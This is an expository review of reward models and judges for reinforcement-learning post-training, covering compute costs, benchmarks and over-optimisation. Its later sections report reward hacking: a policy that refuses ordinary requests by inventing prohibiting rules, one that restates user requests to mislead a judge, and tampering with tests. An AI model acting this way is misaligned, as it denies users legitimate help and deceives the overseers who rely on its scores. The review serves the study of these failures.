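Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, tested scores and critiques separately and together. Their evaluator, Agent-RRM, reads the full record of an agent's work without knowing the correct answer. It reasons about the record, writes a short critique of the flaws and gives a score from 0 to 1. The researchers first trained it to imitate 28,000 judgements by a larger model, then trained it with GRPO. The agents could search the web, run Python, and read files, images and audio.

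The researchers used Agent-RRM in three ways:

- Reagent-C gives the critique to an agent and lets it revise its answer. The agent's weights do not change.
- Reagent-R trains the agent with GRPO, adding 0.3 times the score to a reward for a correct final answer.
- Reagent-U uses the same reward but also has the agent revise each answer after reading the critique. It puts the first attempts and revisions in one group to calculate their advantages.

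Under the combined reward, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.3 and a right one earns at least 1. In a group with both, the score therefore distinguishes among the right answers and among the wrong ones without placing a wrong answer above a right one. Performance was steady with weights between 0.2 and 0.4 and fell slightly at 0.5.

The table shows the percentage of questions each agent answered correctly on the text-only part of GAIA, which tests general assistants, and on WebWalkerQA, which requires finding information by following links through websites. All the agents started from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

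| Agent | GAIA, text only | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 21.4 | 29.0 |
| Reagent-C (critiques, no training) | 25.2 | 35.5 |
| Trained on correct answers only | 34.0 | 43.5 |
| Reagent-R (score added) | 36.9 | 45.3 |
| Reagent-U (score and critiques) | 43.7 | 46.2 |

The appropriate baseline for Reagent-C is the untrained model, which it beat by 3.8 and 6.5 points. Reagent-U received critiques during training but not during testing, so the policy had learned at least something from them. On MATH-500, Reagent-U scored 93.8%, the same as Reagent-C, which needed a critic for every question.

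Adding critiques to the score raised results by a further 6.8 points on GAIA but only 0.9 on WebWalkerQA. The GAIA difference amounts to seven of the 103 text-only questions, so it is less decisive than it looks. Reagent-U also learns from twice as many answers for the same number of first attempts, which may explain part of its lead. Fan and colleagues tested only 8-billion-parameter agents, and a stronger agent might gain less from critiques if it can already find its own mistakes.

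## What each form costs, and systems that mix them

Critiques and repeated judgements can improve the training signal, but a training run may need thousands of rewards at every step. An evaluator uses computation on each answer, takes up GPU memory, and leaves other hardware idle while it runs. People must also collect labels or write rubrics before training starts. Bradley–Terry models take little computation to run but need many labels, while the other forms can often work with fewer labels if they use much more computation.

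### Operations per judgement

A language model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for each token it reads or writes. A judge with 8 billion parameters therefore performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. This estimate ignores attention, the part of the calculation that relates tokens to one another.

Suppose three judges of this size each evaluate an answer that is 1,000 tokens long, including its prompt. The Bradley–Terry model only reads it. The generative critic also writes eight critiques of 800 tokens each. The agentive evaluator takes six steps, writing 500 tokens and reading 1,000 tokens of tool output in each. The last column is for a training step with 1,000 prompts and 16 answers per prompt, which needs 16,000 judgements.

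| Evaluator | Tokens read | Tokens written | Operations per answer | Operations per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | 1,000 | 0 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Critic, eight critiques | 1,000 | 6,400 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Agentive evaluator, six steps | 7,000 | 3,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The critic needs about 7 times as many operations as the Bradley–Terry model, and the agentive evaluator needs 10 times as many, plus whatever its tools use. These figures assume that the software processes the prompt and answer once, then stores and reuses the result. If the critic had to process them again for every critique, it would need 14 times as many operations as the Bradley–Terry model.

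A thinking evaluator that writes 1,000 tokens once would need only twice as many operations as the Bradley–Terry model. But thinking evaluators work best at larger sizes. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 wrote about 900 tokens per verdict on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench. Each of those tokens takes four times as many operations as in the table. If a judge compares answers in pairs, the number of comparisons multiplies the operations again.

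### Why written tokens take so long

Writing one 800-token critique takes fewer operations than reading the 1,000-token prompt and answer, but it takes much longer. A model can process all the tokens it reads in parallel. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible speed for a modern GPU, reading the 1,000 tokens takes 0.04 seconds.

The model writes the critique one token at a time, and for each token the GPU must fetch all the model's weights from memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 16 gigabytes. If the memory supplies 3,000 gigabytes per second, each token takes about 5 milliseconds and the critique takes more than 4 seconds, roughly 100 times as long as reading the input.

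A GPU can generate many critiques at once and use each fetch of the model's weights for all of them, so the wait does not grow in proportion to the number of answers. But one unusually long critique can delay the whole step. An agentive evaluator must also wait for each tool's result before choosing its next action.

Measured delays can be even larger. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed an 8-billion-parameter judge that can answer immediately or reason first. An immediate verdict took 0.12 seconds and a reasoned one 27 seconds, about 230 times as long.

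*Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* described conventional scalar models as the only class fast enough for common use in reinforcement learning. Later measurements are more encouraging. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared training steps that used rule-based rewards with steps that used a language-model judge, which applied a rubric to each answer and also gave it an overall score.

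| Source of the reward | Writing and scoring answers (seconds) | Whole step (seconds) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 154 | 313 | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after all answers are written | 403 | 563 | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, while answers are being written | 291 | 449 | 43% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, while answers are being written | 179 | 337 | 8% |

Scoring answers while the policy was still writing others saved 112 seconds. Switching to the faster judge removed most of the remaining delay but lowered the complete reward system's RewardBench 2 score from 85.1 to 78.1. Both judges use about 3 billion parameters per token, so counting operations would not have predicted the difference in speed.

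### Memory and extra GPUs

These step times do not account for the GPUs that ran the judge. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the judge had 32 GPUs of its own, as many as the policy, yet scoring still took 254 of the 390 seconds in each step early in training. When the policy judged its own answers, scoring took 130 seconds and the whole step took 254. Without a separate judge, training used half as many GPUs, so total GPU time per step fell by about two thirds.

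*RRC* reports that running its critics in parallel and scoring answers asynchronously added almost no training time over its baseline. However, every copy of a critic still needs memory.

The weights of an 8-billion-parameter judge fit easily on one large GPU, but those of a 72-billion-parameter judge take up about 144 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold. Developers can give a judge its own GPUs, which may sit idle during other parts of each training step, or have it share GPUs with the policy and load each model when needed.

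Loading a large judge also takes time. *WeChat-YATT* (2025), which describes a training library of the same name, tested a 72-billion-parameter judge with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and the judge became the main bottleneck. Judging took slightly longer with WeChat-YATT than with a rival library, VeRL, even though the judge had 32 GPUs instead of 24, because moving it in and out of memory took time.

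### The cost of running tools

Running a short Python calculation adds almost no time or compute to a judgement, but running a software project's tests can add a lot. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found that rewards computed without running the code cut training time by up to 50% for ordinary language models, which write one token after another. Checking the code's structure took about as long as a simple text check.

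To use tests, developers also have to install the right software for each project, find the relevant tests and write a program to interpret the results. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this work with an agentive evaluator that inspects a project's code without running it. Given a bug report, a known fix and the policy's proposed fix, the evaluator writes two to four questions, such as whether the change could break another part of the project. Separate agents search the code for answers in parallel, and the evaluator then decides whether the proposed fix is correct.

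This evaluation took 41 to 180 seconds and the policy's work took 2,308 seconds, so the evaluation was at most 7.2% of the total time. An agentive evaluator that would be far too slow for a one-line answer can therefore be practical for a long coding task.

The policy reached 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4% after training with real tests and 60.6% before reinforcement learning. But the evaluator needs a known fix for every bug, and it had learned from 3,700 bugs with test results.

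### Labels and rubrics

Skywork's best scalar models learned from 26 million curated pairs, while the judge in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* learned from 20,000. Across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the Skywork model built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 averages 83.2. The judge, built on the same base model, averages 84.2 if it always reasons and 77.6 if it never does. Reasoning therefore made up for a much smaller set of labels, but it requires extra compute for every verdict. Skywork's Llama-based model still scores higher than the judge on RM-Bench.

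Rubrics can replace human labels entirely. Weng and colleagues had GPT-5 write a rubric for each of their 13,000 training prompts before reinforcement learning began. They also tested an open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which took about six hours on 16 GPUs to process 1,865 prompts, or roughly three GPU-minutes per prompt. GPT-5 took about ten minutes through OpenAI's paid service.

At the open model's rate, writing all 13,000 rubrics would take about 670 GPU-hours, as many as the least compute-intensive of the four policy training runs. However, developers can reuse the rubrics in later runs.

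### Adding cheap checks to a judge

Weng and colleagues also had a language model write small programs to check explicit requirements, such as a word limit. These programs can score thousands of answers with little extra compute. The final reward combines the programs' pass rate with the judge's rubric score and overall score.

To test whether this made the reward steadier, the researchers scored the same answers ten times, using 100 prompts on which some answers met more of the explicit requirements than others. Without the programs, an answer's advantage changed sign between scorings 18.6% of the time. With the programs, this fell to 11.8%, and the top answer met every checkable requirement in 69.5% of scorings, up from 48.0%.

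### Reasoning only when the quick verdict is uncertain

Many judgements are easy, and reasoning about them wastes time. The judge in *CAMEL* first chooses between two answers with a single token, then measures its confidence as

$$c = \left| \log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \right|$$

If *c* is at least 5, meaning the judge gives its choice a probability of about 99.3% or more, the judge stops. Otherwise, it writes a short reflection and gives a final verdict. If it gave loan answer A a probability of 70%, *c* would be only 0.85, so it would write a reflection and might detect the simple interest.

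A judge might repeat its first choice after reflecting. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues trained their judge on every pair twice, once with each answer as the forced first choice. The reward depended only on the final verdict, so the judge had to learn when to switch from the first choice.

The Fast-Slow judge uses two measures of confidence. One is the difference between the probabilities of A and B. The other is the average negative log-probability of the 20 most likely tokens other than A and B. This average is low when the model gives noticeable probability to irrelevant tokens, which suggests that the model is unsure how to respond. The threshold for each measure is its average over the training pairs where the quick verdict was correct.

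For the 8-billion-parameter judge, these thresholds are 0.642 and 15.1. If the judge gives A 70% and B 30%, the difference of 0.4 is below the first threshold. If the second measure is also below its threshold, the software adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which makes the judge reason before deciding. Training with a Bradley–Terry loss taught the judge to give quick verdicts, and training with GRPO taught it to reason.

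According to the paper, the judge reasons only when both measures are low. But on RewardBench, using both measures saved 39% of the tokens, while using the first alone saved 58% and the second alone 43%. If the thresholds were the same, requiring both measures to be low should have saved more tokens than using either alone. The results fit better with a rule in which one low measure is enough to trigger reasoning.

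Across the three benchmarks, the judge stopped after its quick verdict in 5,687 cases, or 39%. It was wrong in 214 of them, and reasoning would have corrected only 64 of those errors. Reasoning can also turn a right verdict into a wrong one, so using it selectively barely reduced accuracy. But token use fell by only 22.5%, and the average time per judgement fell from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds, still more than 100 times as long as a quick verdict.

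### Sending unfamiliar answers to a stronger judge

A judge can also be confidently wrong, especially about answers unlike those in its training data. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, therefore measure how unfamiliar a pair is. Their quick model reads both answers and estimates the difference in reward. It also calculates its uncertainty:

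$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

Here *φ* is a list of numbers that represents the pair, *Σ* summarises which kinds of pair the training data cover poorly, and *λ* sets the scale. For familiar pairs, *u* is close to 1. When *u* exceeds a chosen threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead. The quick model still judges familiar pairs whose answers are nearly tied, because a stronger judge may not help much if people disagree about which is better.

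The table compares all three systems on RM-Bench. For the system by Xu and colleagues, the middle column shows the result at a threshold that sends 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

| System | Quick verdicts only | Selective use of reasoning | Reasoning every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CAMEL*, 14B | 74.8 | 81.9 | 84.2 |
| *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, 8B | 80.3 | 87.9 | 88.2 |
| Xu and colleagues, 8B with DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 |

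The third system loses the most accuracy, 6.2 points, but saves the most time. It judged the whole benchmark in 3,007 seconds, compared with 5,642 for DeepSeek-R1 alone and 518 for the quick model alone. Choosing the same number of pairs at random gave an accuracy of only 77.1, so the uncertainty estimate was useful.

The effect on a trained policy was smaller. With the quick model alone, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won 28.1% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard. Sending 18% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 29.8%, while sending a similar share chosen at random gave 28.5%. The experiments did not include a policy trained with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so the loss in performance from relying mostly on the quick model is unknown.

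### RLAR picks or writes a reward tool

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses an evaluator to suit each question. It starts with a library containing one Skywork scalar model. A GPT-5 agent reads the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, then compares the task with the library's tool descriptions and selects a tool if one is suitable. The choice depends on the agent's judgement rather than on a confidence threshold.

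If nothing in the library is suitable, the agent makes a new tool. For tasks such as conversation, it searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a small specialised reward model and writes the code to run it. For tasks with checkable answers, it considers up to five methods and turns the best into a Python program, which can score any number of answers without GPT-5 judging them. RLAR tests each new program before adding it to the library, and checks the description of each new model against the model's documentation.

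Over 80 training steps, a GPT-5 judge used about 120 million tokens through OpenAI's paid service, and training took 288 GPU-hours. RLAR reduced these to 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU-hours, savings of about 80% and 75%. RLAR needs hardware to run the reward models it finds (eight dedicated A100 GPUs in this experiment), whereas a GPT-5 judge runs on OpenAI's hardware, which the GPU-hours do not include.

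The table compares policies trained with the two systems. The average also includes other tests of mathematics, code and translation.

| Policy | Reward | Average | School mathematics | LeetCode programs | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5 judge | 39.9 | 72.0 | 7.2 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RLAR | 41.7 | 73.6 | 11.7 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5 judge | 45.9 | 92.0 | 21.5 | 78.3 |
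| Qwen3-8B | RLAR | 47.2 | 93.7 | 23.3 | 74.8 |

RLAR did better where a program could check the answer and worse in conversation, where the Llama policy fell below the 69.0 it had scored before training. But GPT-5 also marked the conversation test, which favored policies trained on its scores. In translation, too, policies trained with the GPT-5 judge scored higher when GPT-5 did the marking, while RLAR's scored higher on BLEU, which counts the words and phrases shared with a reference translation.

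In a separate test, an agent chose one of 50 scalar reward models for each of 400 questions from RewardBench 2. The best single model was right 87.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 90.4% when GPT-5.1 chose the model, but only to 88.2% when GPT-4o did, so a cheaper agent would lose most of the gain. Perfect choices would have reached 93.5%. The agent also relies partly on developers' descriptions of their own models, so an outdated or exaggerated description could lead it to choose the wrong one.

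## Test accuracy, and reward hacking when a model trains against each form

Developers usually compare reward models on fixed sets of answers whose quality people or programs have established. These tests are quick, but the answers come from models other than the policy being trained. During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps shifting towards answers that the reward model scores highly, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike any in the test.

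### What RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 measure

Early tests often paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a judge could do well by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write both answers in most pairs. The wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single word. In one example, the right answer links Schrödinger's cat to quantum superposition and the wrong one links it to entanglement. One reward model gave the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, then gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

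RM-Bench has 1,327 questions on chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each right and wrong answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The styles match in three (normal), the right answer has the richer style in three (easy), and the wrong answer has it in three (hard). In 2024, the best model scored 70.1% overall and 46.6% on hard comparisons. Skywork's best scalar model has since reached 92.8% overall and 86.5% on hard comparisons.

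To avoid questions that judges could have seen in training, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from previously unreleased questions by real users. In five of its six domains, the judge has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. These domains are factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and "focus", which means answering the question the user asked. A judge that prefers the good answer in 90% of pairwise comparisons would prefer it to all three bad answers only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Leading models score about 20 points lower on this test than on the original RewardBench.

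The sixth domain, called ties, has questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, that have several right answers. The judge should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, a policy could gain more from switching from "green" to "red" than from correcting a mistake.

### Leading scores by form

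Chen and colleagues (June 2026) compared their Skill-RM, which follows a written procedure and can run code, with other kinds of judge. The comparison included both benchmarks and JudgeBench.

| Judge | Form | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Bradley–Terry | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Bradley–Terry | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
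| Rubric-RM-8B, five votes | Generative critic | 67.3 | 80.6 | 44.4 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Thinking | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| Skill-RM, 27B | Agentive | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM, 122B | Agentive | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |

The best scalar model and the best agentive judge score almost the same, and both score well above the trained critics. A larger base model did not reliably improve Skill-RM's results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 86.8 on RewardBench 2, the highest of the judges described so far, using an evaluation skill drawn from the same benchmark.

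Lambert writes in his textbook chapter *Reward Modeling* that generative reward models tend to score lower than existing reward models on such tests. The two trained critics in the table still do, but Skill-RM does not.

The models have different strengths that the averages don't show. When Malik and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, it scored 89.8 in mathematics, compared with 77.6 for Skywork's best scalar model. The scalar model scored higher on factuality (84.6 to 75.5) and focus (98.4 to 80.5). Gemini can work through a problem before choosing, as the loan question requires.

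Small differences between scores from different papers mean little because scores depend heavily on the test procedure. RM-R1 scored 56.1 on JudgeBench in one paper and 78.8 in an earlier one. Rubric-RM's 44.4 is below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so Chen and colleagues probably counted a verdict as right only if it stayed the same when the answers were swapped. On RewardBench 2, Rubric-RM-8B scored 67.3 in their table but 54.4 in tests by Yue and colleagues. In the latter tests, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 51.3 with its own rubrics and 56.5 without any.

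### Judging long research reports

The answers in these benchmarks are mostly short, but *DeepResearch RewardBench*, by Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), tests judges on research reports, most of them between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. It has 160 pairs of reports, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. The reports in each set differ in length by no more than 10%, so a judge can't rely on length to choose between them.

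The labels come from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which scored the reports against detailed rubrics. Annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them then removed cases where they completely disagreed with the models. The judges in the test do not receive the rubrics.

| Judge | Form | Better of two (%) | Best of three (%) | All three in order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 81.9 | 91.3 | 70.3 |
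| Qwen3-235B, Thinking | Generative | 80.6 | 83.3 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct | Generative | 81.3 | 84.8 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 91.9 | 60.1 | 47.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Bradley–Terry | 68.1 | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Bradley–Terry | 66.3 | 69.6 | 53.6 |

Most of the large generative judges did much better than the scalar models. Long reasoning made no overall difference, since the versions of Qwen3-235B with and without it had the same average across all tasks. The test may favour generative judges, because generative judges also produced its labels. Even so, the Skywork model scored lower than it did on RewardBench 2, which suggests that its training on ordinary answers transfers poorly to long reports.

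The advantage disappeared when the generative judges scored each report separately, and their accuracy on pairs fell by an average of 24.8 points. Qwen3-235B Instruct dropped to 52.5%, well below the scalar models, because the judges scored most reports 80 or 85, which produced many ties. A developer who needs a separate reward for each report therefore cannot rely on the pairwise figures.

Liu and colleagues also examined 52 cases that at least two of three judges got wrong. In 63.5% of them, the judge used criteria unrelated to the rubric. Other judges marked true facts as invented because they lacked the relevant knowledge, or accepted figures that had no real source. Search could help with these last two errors, but the benchmark has so far tested only standalone models without tools.

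### From test scores to trained policies

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicts how useful the model is. They had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions on mathematics, code, general knowledge and instruction-following. The correlation between a model's score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among the best models alone.

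Test accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with each of 17 reward models. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similar results.

The origin of the reward model mattered more. The policy came from Tulu 3, a series of models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. Reward models based on Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct produced much worse policies, even when they scored higher on the benchmark. Policies were also worse when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own policy's base model, rather than use the high-scoring model itself.

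Liu and colleagues compared the RM-Bench scores of four reward models with the performance of policies trained against them with PPO. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, the correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. Squaring these correlations shows that RM-Bench accounts for about 30% of the variation in performance and RewardBench for about 4%. The RM-Bench result is also uncertain (p = 0.07), which is consistent with a sample of only 12 points, presumably four policies on three kinds of task.

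Both sets of PPO experiments used scalar reward models, so their correlations may not hold for generative critics, which can fail in different ways when a policy trains against them.

### Over-optimisation: the 2022 curves

Over-optimisation happens when a policy's reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. Measuring this is difficult because people would have to rate answers throughout the training run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then trained policies against the smaller models. The gold model could then score every policy without the expense of human ratings.

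They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward followed simple curves, one for best-of-N sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α is how quickly true quality improves at first, and β is how quickly the smaller model's errors offset that improvement. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance.

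Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold reward then peaks at *d* = 2. For best-of-N, the divergence is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, so the gold reward peaks at about 150 answers and loses its whole gain at about 24 million. Best-of-N can therefore be fairly safe in practice. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point, and you can't tell from the smaller model's score when the peak has passed.

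Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak gold reward. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance. All the reward models were scalar, so the experiment did not test whether one that reasons would do better.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges compared

Liu, Yu and colleagues, a team from Meta and Yale, addressed that question in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored each answer from 0 to 9, and the team used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3.

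The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores, then trained with GRPO. For a predicted score *ŝ* and a gold score *s*, the GRPO reward was

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

with −1 for an invalid score. An error of three points therefore still earned 0.89. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their answers properly. Before it, 5% to 10% of their outputs were malformed.

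Liu and colleagues then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on general requests, using the judge's expected score as the reward. Runs lasted up to 1,200 steps and took about 120 hours. Runs with a reasoning judge used 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for the judge.

Nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum reward from their own judge. By the gold judge's scores, however, policies trained against non-reasoning judges of every size improved for a while and then got much worse. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it. The gold scores of policies trained against the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept rising.

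The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set, and what happened to the policies trained against it. Agreement is scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Size (billions) | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores by the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 14 | 87.8 | Fell |
| No reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 14 | 89.7 | Fell |
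| Reasoning, GRPO only | 4 | 85.1 | Fell |
| Reasoning, GRPO only | 8 | 86.0 | Fell |
| Reasoning learned from the gold judge | 4 | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| Reasoning learned from the gold judge | 8 | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Agreement on the fixed test was a poor predictor of whether training against a judge would lead to reward hacking. The judge with the highest agreement, 89.7, led to reward hacking, while one with 85.9 did not appear to. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than one point on the test but produced opposite results.

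The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained two more 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter reasoning from the gold judge, averaging 43 and 200 tokens per answer, compared with 982 for the main version. Reward hacking was worst in policies trained with the 43-token judge. The 200-token judge produced better policies, but on average they were still worse than those trained with the 982-token judge. At 1.7 billion parameters, even a reasoning judge led to a decline, though a milder one than a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

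The pattern was the same for judges that compared two answers. The reasoning judge was 94.8% accurate and the non-reasoning judge 90.0%, and only the policy trained with the reasoning judge kept improving, as measured by the gold judge. This training took about six times as long because the judge had to compare every answer with the others in its group.

### What the successful policies had learned

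But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests. It invented a rule prohibiting the request, then added text that presented the refusal as correct. It did this consistently in the 100 examples they inspected.

The gold judge gave such answers high scores. The researchers had already instructed it to penalise answers written to manipulate the score, because preliminary runs had produced similar tricks. They rewrote the instructions to target the new strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

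The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard v2 uses GPT-4.1 to compare each answer with one from a baseline model. The table shows scores for two of the 8-billion-parameter Llama policies alongside much stronger models.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy, judge that compared answers | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama policy, judge that scored answers separately | 89.6 | 39.1 |
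| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |

The policy in the second row misled judges in another way, by restating the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and marked down the other answer for not meeting them.

These scores cast doubt on many other results in this field because researchers often use Arena-Hard or AlpacaEval to show that a new judge produces better policies. A high win rate is convincing only if someone has also read the answers or tested the policy on tasks with checkable results.

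### Does reasoning make a judge safe to train against?

The policies had learned to mislead both the gold judge and the smaller training judge. Rising gold scores are normally good evidence that a judge resists hacking, but they weren't here. The training judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning and probably picked up its weaknesses too. When judges were trained without that reasoning, the policies learned tricks that worked on those judges but not on the gold judge.

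The study therefore supports a narrower claim, that a small judge trained to reason like a larger one can keep agreeing with it after the policy has moved far from the original training data. This is an advantage if the larger judge is reliable, but if it has a blind spot, the policy may learn to exploit it during long training, and checking against the larger judge will not reveal the problem.

Short training runs can easily miss the effect. The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the policies had learned the strategy. Several encouraging results for thinking evaluators come from far shorter runs. For example, the policies in the comparison that showed a benefit from rewarding sound critiques trained for only 100 steps. Their improvement may have been real, but the results do not show what would happen after another thousand steps.

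The experiment's reasoning judges had at most 8 billion parameters and all came from one model family, with one teacher. Liu and colleagues did not collect human ratings, so it is unclear how much the policies improved before they learned to mislead the judges. A stronger judge, or one with a correct answer to compare against, might take longer to exploit. However, an 8-billion-parameter policy exploited much larger judges, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable judge is safe.

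### Rubric-based and agentive evaluators

Rubrics do not prevent reward hacking. In the study by Liu and colleagues, rubrics written by the gold judge raised the non-reasoning judge's agreement, but the policies still hacked it. The policy that Liu and Wang trained with Rubric-ARM likewise learned to claim that it had met the user's requirements. Even with a rubric, a judge that accepts the policy's claims can give credit for something missing from the answer.

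Yu and colleagues explain that occasional errors in applying a rubric matter more during reinforcement learning, because the policy can earn reward from any error that is consistent. On a fixed set of answers, these errors only add noise.

There is less evidence about agentive evaluators. *AgentV-RL* does not train a policy with its evaluator, and OpenReward's policy learned by DPO from fixed preferences, so it could not adapt to the judge. Liu and colleagues did not include a judge with tools in their gold-judge experiments. The most useful result so far comes from *Dockerless*, whose policy did almost as well on real software tests as one trained with such tests, so it had not simply learned to score well with the evaluator. But this is one final score, and the evaluator had a known fix for every bug.

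An evaluator's tools prevent some kinds of reward hacking, such as false claims about an answer's length, but may make others possible. An agent may be able to alter the files, tests or logs that the evaluator inspects. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this environment-level exploitation and give rewritten tests as one example. They place it above three other levels: exploiting surface features such as length, taking hidden shortcuts such as made-up reasoning, and manipulating the judge.

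An evaluator can also gather good evidence but draw the wrong conclusion, as judges in AJ-Bench often did. A policy trained against that evaluator could learn to produce more of the failures it passes.

### Drift penalties and early stopping

The traditional remedy, a penalty for moving away from the reference model, did badly in both gold-judge experiments. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and hacking appeared at every weight. This matches Gao and colleagues' earlier finding with scalar models. The penalty can slow the policy down, but it does not distinguish better answers from more misleading ones.

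Stopping early is more promising if the developer can tell when to stop. With the non-reasoning judges, the developer could have used an independent judge to detect the decline and kept the policy saved at the peak. The gold judge's scores would not have revealed the problem with the reasoning judges. A developer who regularly read a sample of answers would have seen the refusals at once, but subtler errors, such as a wrong balance in a polished explanation of a loan, would take more work to find.

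### Ensembles and refreshed judges

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and takes a cautious combination, such as the lowest score, in the hope that an answer that exploits one model will score poorly on the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a gold model and found that ensembles reduced overoptimization considerably. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because models with similar training often make the same mistakes.

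Both papers used scalar models. Liu and colleagues suggest combining several judges or prompts but did not test the idea. In their experiments, the same policy misled the Qwen3 judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, even though these models come from two companies and differ greatly in size. An ensemble of the three would probably have failed too.

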